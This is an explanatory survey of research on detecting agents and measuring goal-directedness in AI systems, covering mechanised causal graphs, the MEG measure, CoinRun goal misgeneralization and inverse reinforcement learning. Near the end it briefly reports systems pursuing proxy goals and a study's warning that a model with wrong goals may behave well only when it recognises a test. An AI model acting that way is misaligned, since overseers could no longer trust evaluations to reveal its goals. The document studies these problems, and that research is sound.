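Algorithm 2 uses the terminal arrows to label the variables. If a terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, V is a decision and W is a utility, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. All other variables are chance variables. Decisions and utilities belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal arrows connects them, whichever way the arrows point. For the mouse, the only terminal arrow runs from the cheese mechanism to the decision rule. The algorithm therefore finds one agent, whose decision is which way to go and whose utility is getting the cheese. It finds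 no agents in a system where no mechanism responds to any other.

The procedure needs a great many experiments. In a discussion of their forum summary of the paper, Kenton and colleagues estimated that the running time grows roughly with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs to test does grow at that rate, but leave-one-out discovery may have to test each pair under every setting of the other variables. With twenty variables of two values each, there are 380 ordered pairs and 262,144 settings of the remaining eighteen, or about 100 million cases. The paper mentions more efficient discovery methods that rely on extra assumptions.

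In the forum discussion, they also suggested merging variables to reduce the work involved, which they expected to change the number of agents found but not whether any were found. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), however, argues that two plausible choices of variables can give opposite answers.

### What the theorem proves

Theorem 1 says that the two algorithms together recover the true graph, with the correct arrows, decisions, utilities and division into agents, if five assumptions hold:

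1. Each agent has at least one decision and one utility, and causal paths from its decisions to its utilities link them all into one group, with no such links to another agent's group.
2. Every agent plays optimally in every situation, whatever the experimenter does to the mechanisms.
3. If several policies are equally good, an agent always picks the one that comes first in a fixed order of preference.
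4. Only decisions have mechanisms with terminal arrows pointing to them.
5. The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way.

The proof describes an experiment that would detect any decision. Suppose an agent's decision affects its utility through a chain of other variables. The experimenter makes each variable in the chain copy the one before it, so that the agent gets a utility of 1 for choosing option 1 and 0 for choosing option 0. An optimal agent chooses option 1. When the experimenter reverses the last link, the agent switches to option 0, so its decision rule responds to the mechanism of its utility. If the experimenter instead cuts the decision off from everything downstream, both options become equally good. The agent then breaks the tie by a fixed order of preference and always makes the same choice, so the response disappears and the arrow has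 passed both tests.

The theorem shows that, in a system already known to be a game between optimal agents, the algorithms identify the agents and what they want. It doesn't show that everything the algorithms label as a decision in an arbitrary physical system belongs to an agent. Kenton and colleagues say that the algorithms can find every decision under weaker assumptions, but can then also report decisions that aren't real.

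The paper describes the first assumption as the most restrictive and the others as "more benign", but optimality and consistent tie-breaking are also demanding. A mouse might learn that the cheese is usually on the right, and keep turning right out of habit when the floor carries it to a random square. If the cheese moves to the left, the mouse starts turning left, even though its choice no longer makes any difference. Because its rule still responds to the cheese, the arrow fails the second cutting test and Algorithm 2 reports no agent. The mouse wants cheese and adapts to get it, but the algorithm misses it only because it also adapts when its choice has no effect.

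How competent the agent is matters less. A mouse that makes the best choice only 80 per cent of the time still changes its behaviour when the cheese moves, so the experimenter can detect the response. The theorem doesn't cover this mouse, but the procedure could still work as long as the mouse always chooses the same way when its choice has no effect.

### An incentive hidden by the wrong graph

The procedure can also correct mistakes about what a system has an incentive to do. Kenton and colleagues' main example is the *actor-critic*, a common design for systems that learn from rewards. The actor picks an action, A. The critic provides a list, Q, of the reward it predicts for each action. The action affects the state of the world, S, which determines the reward, R. The actor's only aim is to pick the action with the highest predicted reward, so its utility is Y = Q(A), the prediction for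 that action. The critic's only aim is to predict the reward accurately, so its utility is W = −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction is exactly right.

Suppose two actions have rewards of 0.2 and 0.9. A well-trained critic outputs these values, and the actor picks the second action. The experimenter then swaps the actions' effects and retrains the system. The critic's outputs become 0.9 and 0.2, and the actor switches to the first action. But if the experimenter holds the critic's outputs fixed, the actor keeps picking the second. Changes in the world therefore affect the actor only through the critic. One terminal arrow runs from the mechanism of Y to the actor's rule and another from the mechanism of W to the critic's rule, so Algorithm 2 identifies two agents with different utilities.

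A modeller could reasonably have treated the critic as the only agent and the actor as an ordinary variable. In 2019 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave this as a reason to doubt conclusions drawn from such graphs. One standard conclusion is that a lone agent has an incentive to control a variable, as a means to its end, only if the variable lies on a path from its decision to its utility. In the one-agent graph, the critic's list affects its utility only through the prediction, Y. Neither the state nor the reward is on that path, so the analysis implies that the system isn't trying to influence either. Yet the trained system as a whole plainly picks actions for the rewards they bring.

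The two-agent graph avoids this false conclusion, but it can't be used to reach the true one because the analysis of incentives works only for a single agent. Kenton and colleagues say a multi-agent version would have to be developed. They also offer a simpler graph that contains only the action, the state and the reward, with one agent that maximises reward. In this graph the state lies on the path from action to reward, so the analysis identifies the missing incentive.

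They gave no argument that this simpler graph legitimately describes the same system. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) supply one in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, using the theory of causal abstraction, which sets out when a simple causal model faithfully represents a more detailed one. They extend the theory to models that contain agents and show that a single reward-seeking agent is a valid abstraction of the actor and critic together. They apply the same method to voting rules, to measure how far each turns a group of voters into a collective agent.

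The equivalence depends on the critic accurately predicting the rewards of actions that the actor doesn't take. Suppose the rewards are again 0.2 and 0.9, but the critic lists 0.2 and 0. The actor picks the first action and receives 0.2, as predicted. The critic's score is perfect and the actor has picked the highest number on the list, so neither can improve its score by changing, even though the pair is missing most of the available reward. In practice, the actor has to try other actions occasionally so that the critic can correct its list.

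Kenton and colleagues' second example is a recommender system, which chooses content for its users. One worry is that such systems push users towards extreme views, because extreme users are easier to predict and so bring in more clicks. Everitt and others had proposed rewarding the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of for actual clicks. In the ordinary graph, no path from the recommendation to the reward passes through the user's later opinions, so the design looks safe.

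The mechanised graph shows a gap in this argument. If engineers train the click predictor on past users, its predictions already reflect how recommendations changed those users' opinions. If people began to respond differently to recommended content, the predictor would change, and so would the policy trained on it. The recommender therefore adapts to how its recommendations influence people, which is what Kenton and colleagues mean by influencing someone in a goal-directed way. If engineers built the predictor another way, the gap might not exist, but the ordinary graph looks the same in both cases. Kenton and colleagues conclude that one can safely read incentives off an ordinary graph only if no mechanism other than a decision rule responds to another mechanism.

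### Agents that merge or go missing

Kenton and colleagues give two examples where the algorithms fail because the first assumption doesn't hold. In one, a robot watches a person act and tries to help without knowing the person's preferences. Both have the same utility. Algorithm 1 produces the correct mechanised graph, but Algorithm 2 groups decisions by the utilities they share, so it reports the person and the robot as a single agent. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a condition about what each agent remembers might separate them, but leave this to future work.

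An informal experiment described on an internet forum had a similar problem with a different method. A programmer simulated some simple machines in a shared environment, recorded their variables, and grouped together variables that carried information about one another. This method grouped separate solar panels as one agent because they all responded to sunlight in the same way. It also merged machines that interacted or shared resources. The method relied only on observation. An intervention could separate the panels, since covering one wouldn't affect the others. But it wouldn't separate the robot from the person, because Algorithm 2 merges them based on their goals, not their behaviour.

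The other failure involves an agent whose decision affects its utility only through another agent's policy. For example, a town that wants jobs sets a yearly tax on factories. A company knows the town's usual policy but has to decide whether to build before the town announces this year's rate. The rate affects the company's profit, and the company's decision affects the town's jobs. Announcing an unusually low rate this year creates no jobs, because the company has already decided. But if the town adopts a policy of low rates, the company will build.

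The town is clearly an agent, but its decision doesn't affect its utility in the object-level graph. The only causal route runs from the town's decision rule to the company's decision rule, and from there to the jobs. Kenton and colleagues' assumptions rule out agents using this kind of route, so Algorithm 2 labels both the tax and the jobs as chance variables. The same structure appears whenever an agent relies on a reputation or a threat. Kenton and colleagues raise but don't answer the question of which agents learn to influence the world through their policies this way.

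### What makes something a mechanism?

MacDermott and colleagues raise a more basic objection. The method in *Discovering Agents*, which Matt MacDermott and Tom Everitt also co-authored, depends on dividing the variables into mechanisms and object-level variables but does not define what a mechanism is.

Their example is the mouse that can see the cheese. The cheese's position influences the mouse's move and the result, and the move also influences the result. In Kenton and colleagues' version, the cheese mechanism influences the mouse's decision rule and the result, and the decision rule also influences the result. The two causal structures are identical, but the algorithm finds an agent only if someone labels variables as mechanisms, because without those labels there are no arrows between mechanisms. The mouse does the same thing in both cases, so the answer depends on the labels alone.

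A reader of the forum summary argued that to apply the definition to a physical system, such as an ant that fights for its queen or a spinal reflex, we would first have to decide what counts as the system's policy. The reader concluded that the definition shows how hard it is to identify agents more than it shows how to do it.

In reply, Kenton and colleagues pointed to an appendix of their paper that derives the division from repetition. What happens anew in each round is object-level, and what governs all the rounds is a mechanism. Their example is a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses one of several options and receives a payoff. Its policy in the second round depends on what it chose and received in the first. If we leave the first round's choice and payoff out of the graph, there is a direct arrow from the first round's payoff mechanism to the second round's policy. Merging the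 two rounds then gives the ordinary mechanised graph, with an arrow from the payoff mechanism to the policy.

Distinguishing one-off changes from lasting ones largely resolves MacDermott and colleagues' example if the game repeats. When someone hides the cheese afresh before every run, its position is an object-level variable, and moving it once tests only whether the mouse reacts to what it sees. To test for agency, the experimenter would have to make a lasting change, such as rebuilding the squares so that going left always takes the mouse to the right, and see whether the mouse learns to go the opposite way.

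The answer still depends on what counts as a round. If the cheese stays in place for a hundred moves, its position is object-level when those moves make up one round, but part of a mechanism when each move is a separate round. Another forum reader objected that some agents, including people, can change their policy in response to a single event. An event in one round would then directly influence a mechanism, which the formalism doesn't allow, and Algorithm 1 would stop with an error. The appendix therefore gives a clear division for systems that learn slowly over many similar episodes, as most do in training, but not for a person who changes plans halfway through a conversation.

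### Degrees of agency

MacDermott and colleagues also object that the method shows only whether something is an agent, not to what degree. A mouse that goes right 55 per cent of the time when the cheese is usually on the right, and 45 per cent when it is usually on the left, gets the same arrow as a mouse that switches sides completely. They prefer a continuous measure of how well a goal predicts behaviour.

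One could answer this objection by recording how large the response is, not just whether there is one. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) instead breaks Kenton and colleagues' definition into three abilities: producing actions that serve an objective, representing how actions lead to outcomes, and adapting when that relationship changes. Each ability comes in levels. In the paper's comparison, a thermostat reacts to the temperature but neither models outcomes nor adapts. A robotic gripper updates its policy after a failed grasp, and a person can reconsider a whole strategy.

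This makes agency a matter of degree, but Miehling and colleagues assign the levels from general descriptions of each kind of system, not from experiments. They also require a system to represent internally the link between actions and outcomes, whereas Kenton and colleagues' original test depends only on whether the policy changes.

Jørgensen and colleagues show that even a yes-or-no definition needs a further condition. They define an agent as something that responds rationally to a utility function in every situation. But every variable does this if the utility function gives all outcomes the same value, so this definition alone would make every variable an agent. They therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if its policy changes between at least two settings of the other mechanisms, which is true of the mouse but not of the rock.

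Jørgensen and colleagues also revise how the graph represents what agents want. They treat a utility as a function of variables in the model, whereas Kenton and colleagues assume that each agent's utility is itself one of the variables. That assumption causes a problem if, for example, one agent wants as many bicycles in the world as possible and another wants as few as possible. Their utilities would be logically linked, since both depend entirely on the number of bicycles, and no experimenter could change one while holding the other fixed. MacDermott and colleagues had made a similar change, and treat utilities as hypotheses about a system's mental states that an observer adds to the causal model.

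### Could anyone run the experiments?

The last objection is that the algorithm is theoretical. MacDermott and colleagues say that nobody can apply it in practice, whereas they implemented their own measure and tested it on small problems. Kenton and colleagues mostly accept this. In the forum discussion, they said that the work is mainly valuable for clarifying concepts, and that being able to run the experiment in principle matters more than actually running it. A reader replied that the paper repeatedly refers to empirical data and real systems.

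The actor-critic and recommender examples show that a thought experiment can correct a mistaken graph without any data if the modeller already knows how the system learns. In those examples, the modeller also knew what each part of the system was trained to do. An unfamiliar trained network comes with no such description, so the experimenter would have to work out its variables, change its surroundings in many ways, and give it a chance to adapt each time. Kenton and colleagues expect this to be easiest in software simulations, where experiments take few resources. Whether a network can adapt at all after training ends is a separate problem.

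MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that, without interventions, their measure covers only the situations the system usually encounters. A false goal may predict the system's behaviour there as well as the true one but fail when the situation changes. They suggest that combining their measure with interventions like Kenton and colleagues' might distinguish the two goals, but leave this to future work.

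## How well does a goal predict what a system does?

MacDermott and colleagues' *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) measures how much better than chance a goal predicts a system's actions. It compares a goal only with random guessing, whereas Orseau and colleagues compared goals with a class of devices.

### From a goal to a prediction

A utility function alone doesn't predict any actions, because a system may pursue it well or badly. For each achievable level of expected utility, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the most random policy that reaches it. This gives them a family of predictions ranging from the worst possible performance to the best.

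"Most random" here means having the highest *entropy*. The entropy of a choice is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability of the option the system chooses. It is 0 for a choice that always comes out the same way and ln 2, or about 0.69, for a fair coin flip.

Suppose an observer knows only that a mouse gets the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The observer has no reason to think the mouse does better on one side, so the sensible prediction is 80 per cent whether the cheese is on the left or the right. A mouse that always succeeds on the left and succeeds 60 per cent of the time on the right would also fit what the observer knows, but the even policy has the highest entropy (0.50, compared with 0.34 for the lopsided mouse). In 1957 the physicist Edwin Jaynes proposed the general principle of using the probability distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit what you know,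 because any other adds an assumption.

For a single decision, the most random policies all make the probability of an action proportional to exp(β × the action's expected utility), where β is the *rationality parameter*. At β = 0, every action is equally likely. As β grows, the best action becomes more likely. When β is positive, a disastrous action is always less likely than a slightly bad one.

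MEG is the score of the best prediction in the family minus the score of a uniform guess:

MEG(π) = max E_π [ Σ ( log π_maxent(D | observations) − log(1/|D|) ) ]

Here π is the policy the system follows, and E_π is the average over the behaviour π produces. The sum runs over the system's decisions D, and |D| is the number of options in each. The maximum is over the family of maximum entropy policies, π_maxent, for the chosen utility function.

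The mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, and the utilities are +1 and −1 as before. A policy in the family goes towards the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β). This equals 0.8 when e^2β = 4, so the best-fitting rationality parameter is β = ln 2. The average log-probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50 under this prediction and −0.69 under a uniform guess. The mouse's MEG is therefore −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 *nats*, the unit of information used with natural logarithms. A mouse that always goes to the cheese is perfectly predictable, so its MEG is 0 + 0.69 = 0.69 nats.

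The lopsided mouse also has an MEG of 0.19, although someone who had watched it could predict its moves better than that. For single decisions and in MDPs, a system's MEG for a known utility function depends only on the expected utility it achieves, which follows from the form of the maximum entropy policies. The score is the amount of randomness any policy must give up to do that well. For a known goal, MEG therefore turns performance into evidence, regardless of how the system achieves it.

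### Units, bounds and avoidance

Utility has no natural unit, so doubling every number in a utility function shouldn't change how goal-directed a system is. An older method, Brian Ziebart's maximum causal entropy approach to inverse reinforcement learning, doesn't guarantee this if an observer plugs in a utility function directly, because that amounts to fixing β at 1. MacDermott and colleagues report that doubling the mouse's utilities would then improve the prediction's score from −0.13 to −0.018. These figures fit a mouse that always reaches the cheese. For the mouse that reaches it 80 per cent of the time, doubling worsens the score from −0.53 to −0.82, which is lower than a coin toss would score. MEG avoids the problem because the observer refits β each time, so if the utilities double, the best β halves and the prediction stays the same.

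MacDermott and colleagues prove this for multiplication by any number except zero, including negative numbers. A mouse that goes *away* from the cheese with probability 0.8 therefore also has an MEG of 0.19, with β equal to −ln 2. They defend this by arguing that MEG measures how unlikely it is that a system's performance is an accident, and that reliably missing the cheese is as hard to do by accident as reliably finding it. But they accept that one might prefer a negative score for avoidance, which only requires negating MEG whenever the system does worse than chance. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a scale on which 1 is full goal-directedness, 0 is random performance and negative scores are worse than random.

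MEG is never negative, and it can't exceed the sum of ln |D| over all the decisions. This upper bound is 0.69 for one choice between two options and about 13.9 for ten choices among four options. Longer tasks give a system more opportunity to show evidence of a goal, so a raw score of 10 means little unless we know how many decisions and options the task has.

A system gets the maximum score if it follows the only optimal policy. If two of four options are equally good, the best prediction gives each a probability of one half, and a system that always takes one of the two scores 0.69 out of a possible 1.39. If a goal values all outcomes equally, every policy is optimal and scores zero. Adding such a goal to the list in Orseau and colleagues' test would have led the test to classify a random walker as an agent.

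The score is also zero for any goal that the system can't affect. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* objects to this with the example of a mouse in a maze that contains no cheese. The mouse may be searching hard, but its MEG for getting cheese is zero, the same as for a mouse wandering at random. The paper also replaces the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, and suggests that the result then depends on how we draw the causal graph.

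In the black hole, all policies have the same expected utility, so the only maximum entropy policy is the uniform one and the score is zero on any graph. The empty maze, however, shows a real limitation. An onlooker who knew that the mouse expected cheese behind the third door could predict its path well, but MEG, like the balloon test, doesn't account for false beliefs. MacDermott and colleagues say that a low score means a lack of evidence for a goal, not evidence that the goal is absent.

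### When nobody knows the goal

An observer often has only a vague suspicion about a system's goal. MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences, though nobody knows in which direction. The observer then picks *target variables*, such as the users' later preferences, and takes the highest MEG for any utility function defined on them. If the only target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are three utility functions to try, because the units of utility don't matter: one that assigns higher utility to getting the cheese, one that assigns higher utility to not getting it, and one that assigns both outcomes the same utility.

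The score can depend heavily on which targets the observer chooses. If the only target is the square where the mouse ends up, the score for the mouse that always goes to the cheese drops from 0.69 to zero. The mouse goes left half the time and right half the time, so no preference between the squares predicts its moves better than chance. Similarly, a robot that fetches tea or coffee on request seems to have no consistent preference between drinks unless the observer includes the request among the targets. An observer can also include too much, since any deterministic policy gets the maximum score if its own actions are among the targets.

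MacDermott and colleagues prove a result about targets that applies to a mouse that can affect whether it gets cheese only by opening a door. If nothing else connects the mouse's choice with the cheese, its MEG for the door is at least as high as its MEG for the cheese. To see why, suppose an open door leads to cheese 90 per cent of the time and a closed one 10 per cent. If cheese is worth +1 and no cheese −1, an open door is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and a closed door −0.8. If we use these averages as a utility function for the door, every policy has the same expected utility as it did with the cheese utilities, so the same maximum entropy policies are available and predict the mouse equally well.

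They call the door a *pseudo-terminal* goal, because the mouse wants it only as a means but behaves as if it wanted it for its own sake. This lets an observer look for evidence of long-term goals in the near future. If a firm's decisions today affect next year's profits only through the state of the firm tomorrow, then a firm that is goal-directed towards next year's profits is at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow's state. The theorem doesn't apply to the square where the mouse ends up. That square also lies between the mouse's choice and the cheese, but the cheese's position influences both the choice and the result, and the scores were zero for the square and 0.69 for the cheese. Where the theorem does apply, MEG can't separate means from ends. Kenton and colleagues' cutting test can, at least in principle, by disconnecting the door from the cheese and checking whether the mouse still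 opens it.

### Computing the score

In an MDP, an early action affects which actions are available later, so the observer has to work backwards from the last step. MacDermott and colleagues use Ziebart's *soft value iteration*. Ordinary planning gives each state the value of the best action available there. The soft version replaces the best value with

(1/β) × log Σ exp(β × value of each action)

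which adds a bonus for randomness. If a state offers two moves worth 1 and −1, and β is ln 2, its soft value is 1.32. That is the 0.6 of expected utility from moving as the example mouse does, plus 0.72 for the entropy of its choice. Once every state has a soft value, the probability of each action follows from the same exponential rule as for a single decision.

Algorithm 1 finds the best β for a known utility function. It starts with some β, computes the soft policy, and compares that policy's expected utility with that of the observed policy. The algorithm raises β if the observed policy does better and lowers it if the observed policy does worse. In the mouse example, the soft policy at β = 0 has an expected utility of 0, while the mouse's policy has 0.6, so the algorithm raises β until the two match at β = ln 2. The score has only one maximum as β varies, so the algorithm always approaches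 the right answer. For an optimal system, β would grow without limit, but the score still converges.

When the utility function is unknown, Algorithm 2 represents it as a neural network and uses gradient steps to adjust the network's weights along with β. The algorithm may stop at a local maximum. The utility function it finds predicts the behaviour as well as the resulting score indicates, but another may predict it better, so the score is a lower bound on the true MEG. If the observer has to estimate the soft values by sampling, the lower bound is itself approximate.

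### CliffWorld

MacDermott and colleagues tried both algorithms on CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The system starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. Each step gives a reward of +10 on the goal square, −10 on a cliff square and −1 anywhere else. With probability 0.3, wind also blows the system one square up, towards the cliff.

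One experiment extended the goal from one square to as many as four, with an optimal policy computed for each version. The known-utility score uses the actual reward, and the unknown-utility score uses the best utility function over squares that the neural network found.

| Goal squares | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
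| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

The paper says the scores in the known-utility column fall as the task gets easier, because success at an easy task is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The scores do fall up to three squares, but they rise again at four. The paper doesn't discuss this rise, which can't be due to chance because the known-utility calculation involves no randomness.

The unknown-utility score stays between 32 and 36 because the optimal policy always moves towards the nearest part of the goal. A utility function that rewards only the squares in that part is harder to satisfy than the real one, so it predicts the policy's moves more precisely. The goal that best explains the system's behaviour is therefore narrower than the goal it was built to pursue.

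The top row also shows that the search gives only a lower bound. The unknown-utility score should be that of the best utility function over squares, so it should be at least 37.8, provided the network can represent the actual reward. The average over several runs was 34.3, so the search usually missed a utility function that the experimenters already knew.

In the other experiment they made the policy worse on purpose, by having it take random moves with probability ε.

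| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall towards zero, as they should. (The tiny rise in the middle column at the end would make sense if the random moves exclude the best one. With four possible moves, ε = 0.75 would then be pure chance and ε = 0.9 would be worse than chance, which also counts as evidence.)

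A policy that makes nine good moves out of ten scores only 2.4 for the real reward, while the optimal policy for a single goal square scores 37.8. This is probably because the first policy is as likely to slip next to the cliff as anywhere else, whereas the maximum entropy model assumes that a competent system makes disastrous mistakes much less often than harmless ones. The slips near the cliff sharply lower the policy's expected utility, so the best fit is a system that barely pursues the reward. The neural network can fit a utility function that penalises falling less, which predicts the same moves far better. A low score for a known goal may therefore show only that the system's mistakes are of a kind the model treats as unlikely. Orseau and colleagues' rule would fit this policy very well, since it assumes this kind of mistake.

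### What an observer needs

An observer can estimate a system's policy from recordings of its behaviour, but can't calculate MEG from recordings alone. The observer also has to run other policies in the same environment to find out how random a policy could be and still do as well. MacDermott and colleagues point out that with this approach, nobody needs to write down a causal model or worry that it leaves out a hidden common cause. But the approach only works for systems whose environment we can simulate or repeat.

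The calculation may also need too much computing power for larger problems. CliffWorld has 40 squares, and the experiments ran on a laptop. MacDermott and colleagues expect that computing MEG exactly may be intractable when there are many variables, and describe their experiments as preliminary.

Predicting a system's behaviour from its goal takes more computation when other agents are involved. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes two mice that move at the same moment and race for one piece of cheese. The best move for each depends on what the other will do, so the observer has to solve a game, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Even if one mouse moves first, the other has to judge whether a step away from the cheese is a bluff or the result of a poor sense of smell. The observer can keep the problem small by treating the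 second mouse as part of the environment, but the predictions will fail if the mice respond to each other.

### Two goals that coincide in training

MEG is valid only *on distribution*, in the range of situations from which the observed behaviour was drawn. The rock in the pipe can score very differently when only the situations change. If there are 100 possible sizes and only one blocks the pipe, the rock's MEG for blocking it is ln 100, or 4.6, the highest possible score. If someone tries the same rock in ten pipes of different widths and it fits one, its MEG falls to 0.14.

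Trained systems can mislead an observer in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play simple video games and then changed the games. In CoinRun, a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and enemies, and earns a reward for touching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the network still played skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*, meaning that a system keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them for something other than what its designers rewarded.

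The same effect appeared in other experiments. A network trained on mazes with cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another network, trained to reach a yellow line, was offered a red line and a yellow gem, and it went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. In a third game, the network needed keys to open chests and was rewarded only for opening chests. It trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, it took detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of the keys.

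During training in CoinRun, "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were the same event under every policy. Their MEG scores would therefore have been identical, and no amount of watching or computing could have separated them. A mouse that always goes right, in a world where the cheese is usually on the right, gives the exact numbers:

| Where the cheese is | MEG for "get the cheese" | MEG for "go right" |
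|---|---|---|
| Always on the right | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| On the right in half the runs | 0 | 0.69 |
| Always on the left | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Mixing the cheese's positions across runs shows which goal is false. Moving the cheese to the left in every run doesn't show this, because the mouse then misses it every time, and MEG gives the same score for avoiding a goal as for reaching it. Distinguishing goals this way requires either varied situations or the signed version of MEG.

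An intervention can distinguish between two goals only if they predict different behaviour in the changed environment. After Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, the network might still have been aiming either to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and in all 114 cases where the character reached it, the character kept going right and passed through. The network was the actor in an actor-critic system, and its critic gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The actor and critic had learned different proxies for the coin, which nobody could have discovered from the original levels.

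Langosco and colleagues also ran a version of Orseau and colleagues' test on changed situations, which seems to be the closest anyone has come to an interventional measure of this kind. They built example paths on a small grid and allowed every accessible square as a possible goal. A path to the goal's old location had a negative log-likelihood of 14.1 under the agent explanation and 30 under the device explanation, so it almost certainly came from an agent, though one with the wrong goal. A path that got stuck after the starting point changed had values of 72 under the agent explanation and 69 under the device explanation, giving a probability of agency of about 0.07. The test can therefore distinguish a system that has lost its abilities from one that has kept them and is going to the wrong place. However, these paths were constructed examples, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that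 a useful prior over goals is hard to define and that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

Varied training makes the problem rarer. When just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels had a randomly placed coin, the network went for the coin much more often. Standard training maximises the average reward over all levels, so a network with the wrong goal loses little if the levels that expose it are rare. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares this with minimising the worst-case *regret*, the gap between the reward a network gets on a level and the most it could have got. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training comes close to the best average, but not when it comes close to the smallest worst-case regret. In its grid experiments, regret-based methods were more robust than standard training,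 though they didn't always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

### Measuring MEG after an intervention

MacDermott and colleagues suggested fixing this by computing MEG in changed situations where the two goals lead to different actions. Results from inverse reinforcement learning support the idea. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish two reasons why an observer can't pin down a reward function. The first is harmless, since some reward functions differ only in their units, such as dollars and cents, and lead to the same behaviour everywhere. The second is that two truly different goals may lead to the same actions in the one environment the observer has seen. They prove that an experimenter who can freely redesign the environment can remove this second ambiguity completely, and that the number of experiments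 needed grows only logarithmically. If only certain environments are available, choosing the most informative one at each step is close to the best strategy.

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) studies agents that follow the same kind of soft policy that MEG uses. It shows that even an observer who knows such a policy exactly can assign any value to each state and still find a reward function that fits the policy. For example, on a grid of 40 squares with four moves in each, a reward function that depends on both the square and the move has 160 unknown values, but the policy supplies only 120 independent numbers, so 40 values remain free. An observer who also sees the agent pursue the same reward in a sufficiently different environment can determine the reward function up to a constant added to every reward. *Identifiability and Generalizability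 from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a condition for checking whether a particular set of environments is different enough.

All this assumes that both the observer and the agent know how the environment works. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows what happens when the agent's beliefs are uncertain. In its example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, with the goal of helping patients recover. It has learned exactly how often each treatment works and how often patients have high or low blood pressure. The patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen. Under one, the first treatment will now work 20 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. Under the other, the first will work 80 per cent of the time and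 the second 40 per cent. An observer who knows the AI's goal exactly still can't tell which treatment it will choose.

This complicates MacDermott and colleagues' suggestion. If a goal stops predicting a system's behaviour after an intervention, we may have attributed the wrong goal, or the system may have that goal but mistaken beliefs about the new situation. Bellot and colleagues prove that observations from several environments narrow down what a system might do. They also prove that if the system learns only that something has changed, but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any action.

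Goals are also harder to infer from behaviour when a system can recognise a test. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that a system with the wrong goals might behave as its designers want whenever that serves those goals, and combines behavioural tests with an examination of the system's internal states. If such a system recognised an intervention as a test, its response would not reveal whether it had the intended goals or the wrong ones.

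Nobody appears to have published an interventional version of MEG. The arithmetic for any one changed environment would be the same as before, but its designer would have to choose which changes to include, how much weight to give each, and whether to use one β for them all. For the mouse that always goes right, fitting a single β over an equal mix of left and right cheese positions correctly gives "get the cheese" a score of zero, while fitting a separate β to each position gives it 0.69 both times.

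## Do the answers depend on who is looking?

Every policy maximises some utility function. A function that gives every outcome the same value makes every policy optimal. Another, like the brick's, rewards the system for behaving exactly as it does. The triviality problem is that "it acts as if it had a goal" is therefore true of everything, so it can't separate agents from other objects.

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) proved a strong version of it in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*. They attribute to a system a goal, which is to make some success event happen at least once, and a belief about which world it is in. They show that for every deterministic policy (one that leaves nothing to chance), some combination of goal and believed world makes that policy the only optimal one. In the world they construct, the first departure from the system's actual behaviour makes success permanently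 impossible. A clock that ticks once a second would then count as perfectly rational if we attribute to it the belief that one missed tick would make success impossible.

No goal can single out a policy that involves chance. If it is optimal for a mouse to go left half the time and right half the time, then left and right must be equally good, and always going left is also optimal. The policies a goal can single out are therefore exactly the deterministic ones, which include those of clocks as well as chess programs. McGregor and colleagues describe this as "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'" and say that a test like Orseau and colleagues' has to overcome it.

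Allowing any beliefs makes the problem worse. A mouse that turns right may want cheese and believe it is on the right, or fear cheese and believe it is on the left. Both explanations make the mouse perfectly rational. With the walker who hates coffee but still ends up in the café, an observer at least had to assume that the walker was bad at avoiding it.

### Keeping out made-to-order goals

Each of the three definitions can handle this problem. Orseau and colleagues can accept that a made-to-order goal always exists, because a prior that favours short descriptions gives it little weight. The problem doesn't arise on their grid, because the observer listed only four goals.

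Kenton and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring the system to adapt. Everything the rock in the pipe does is consistent with a goal of being exactly its own size, but the rock fails their test because it doesn't adapt.

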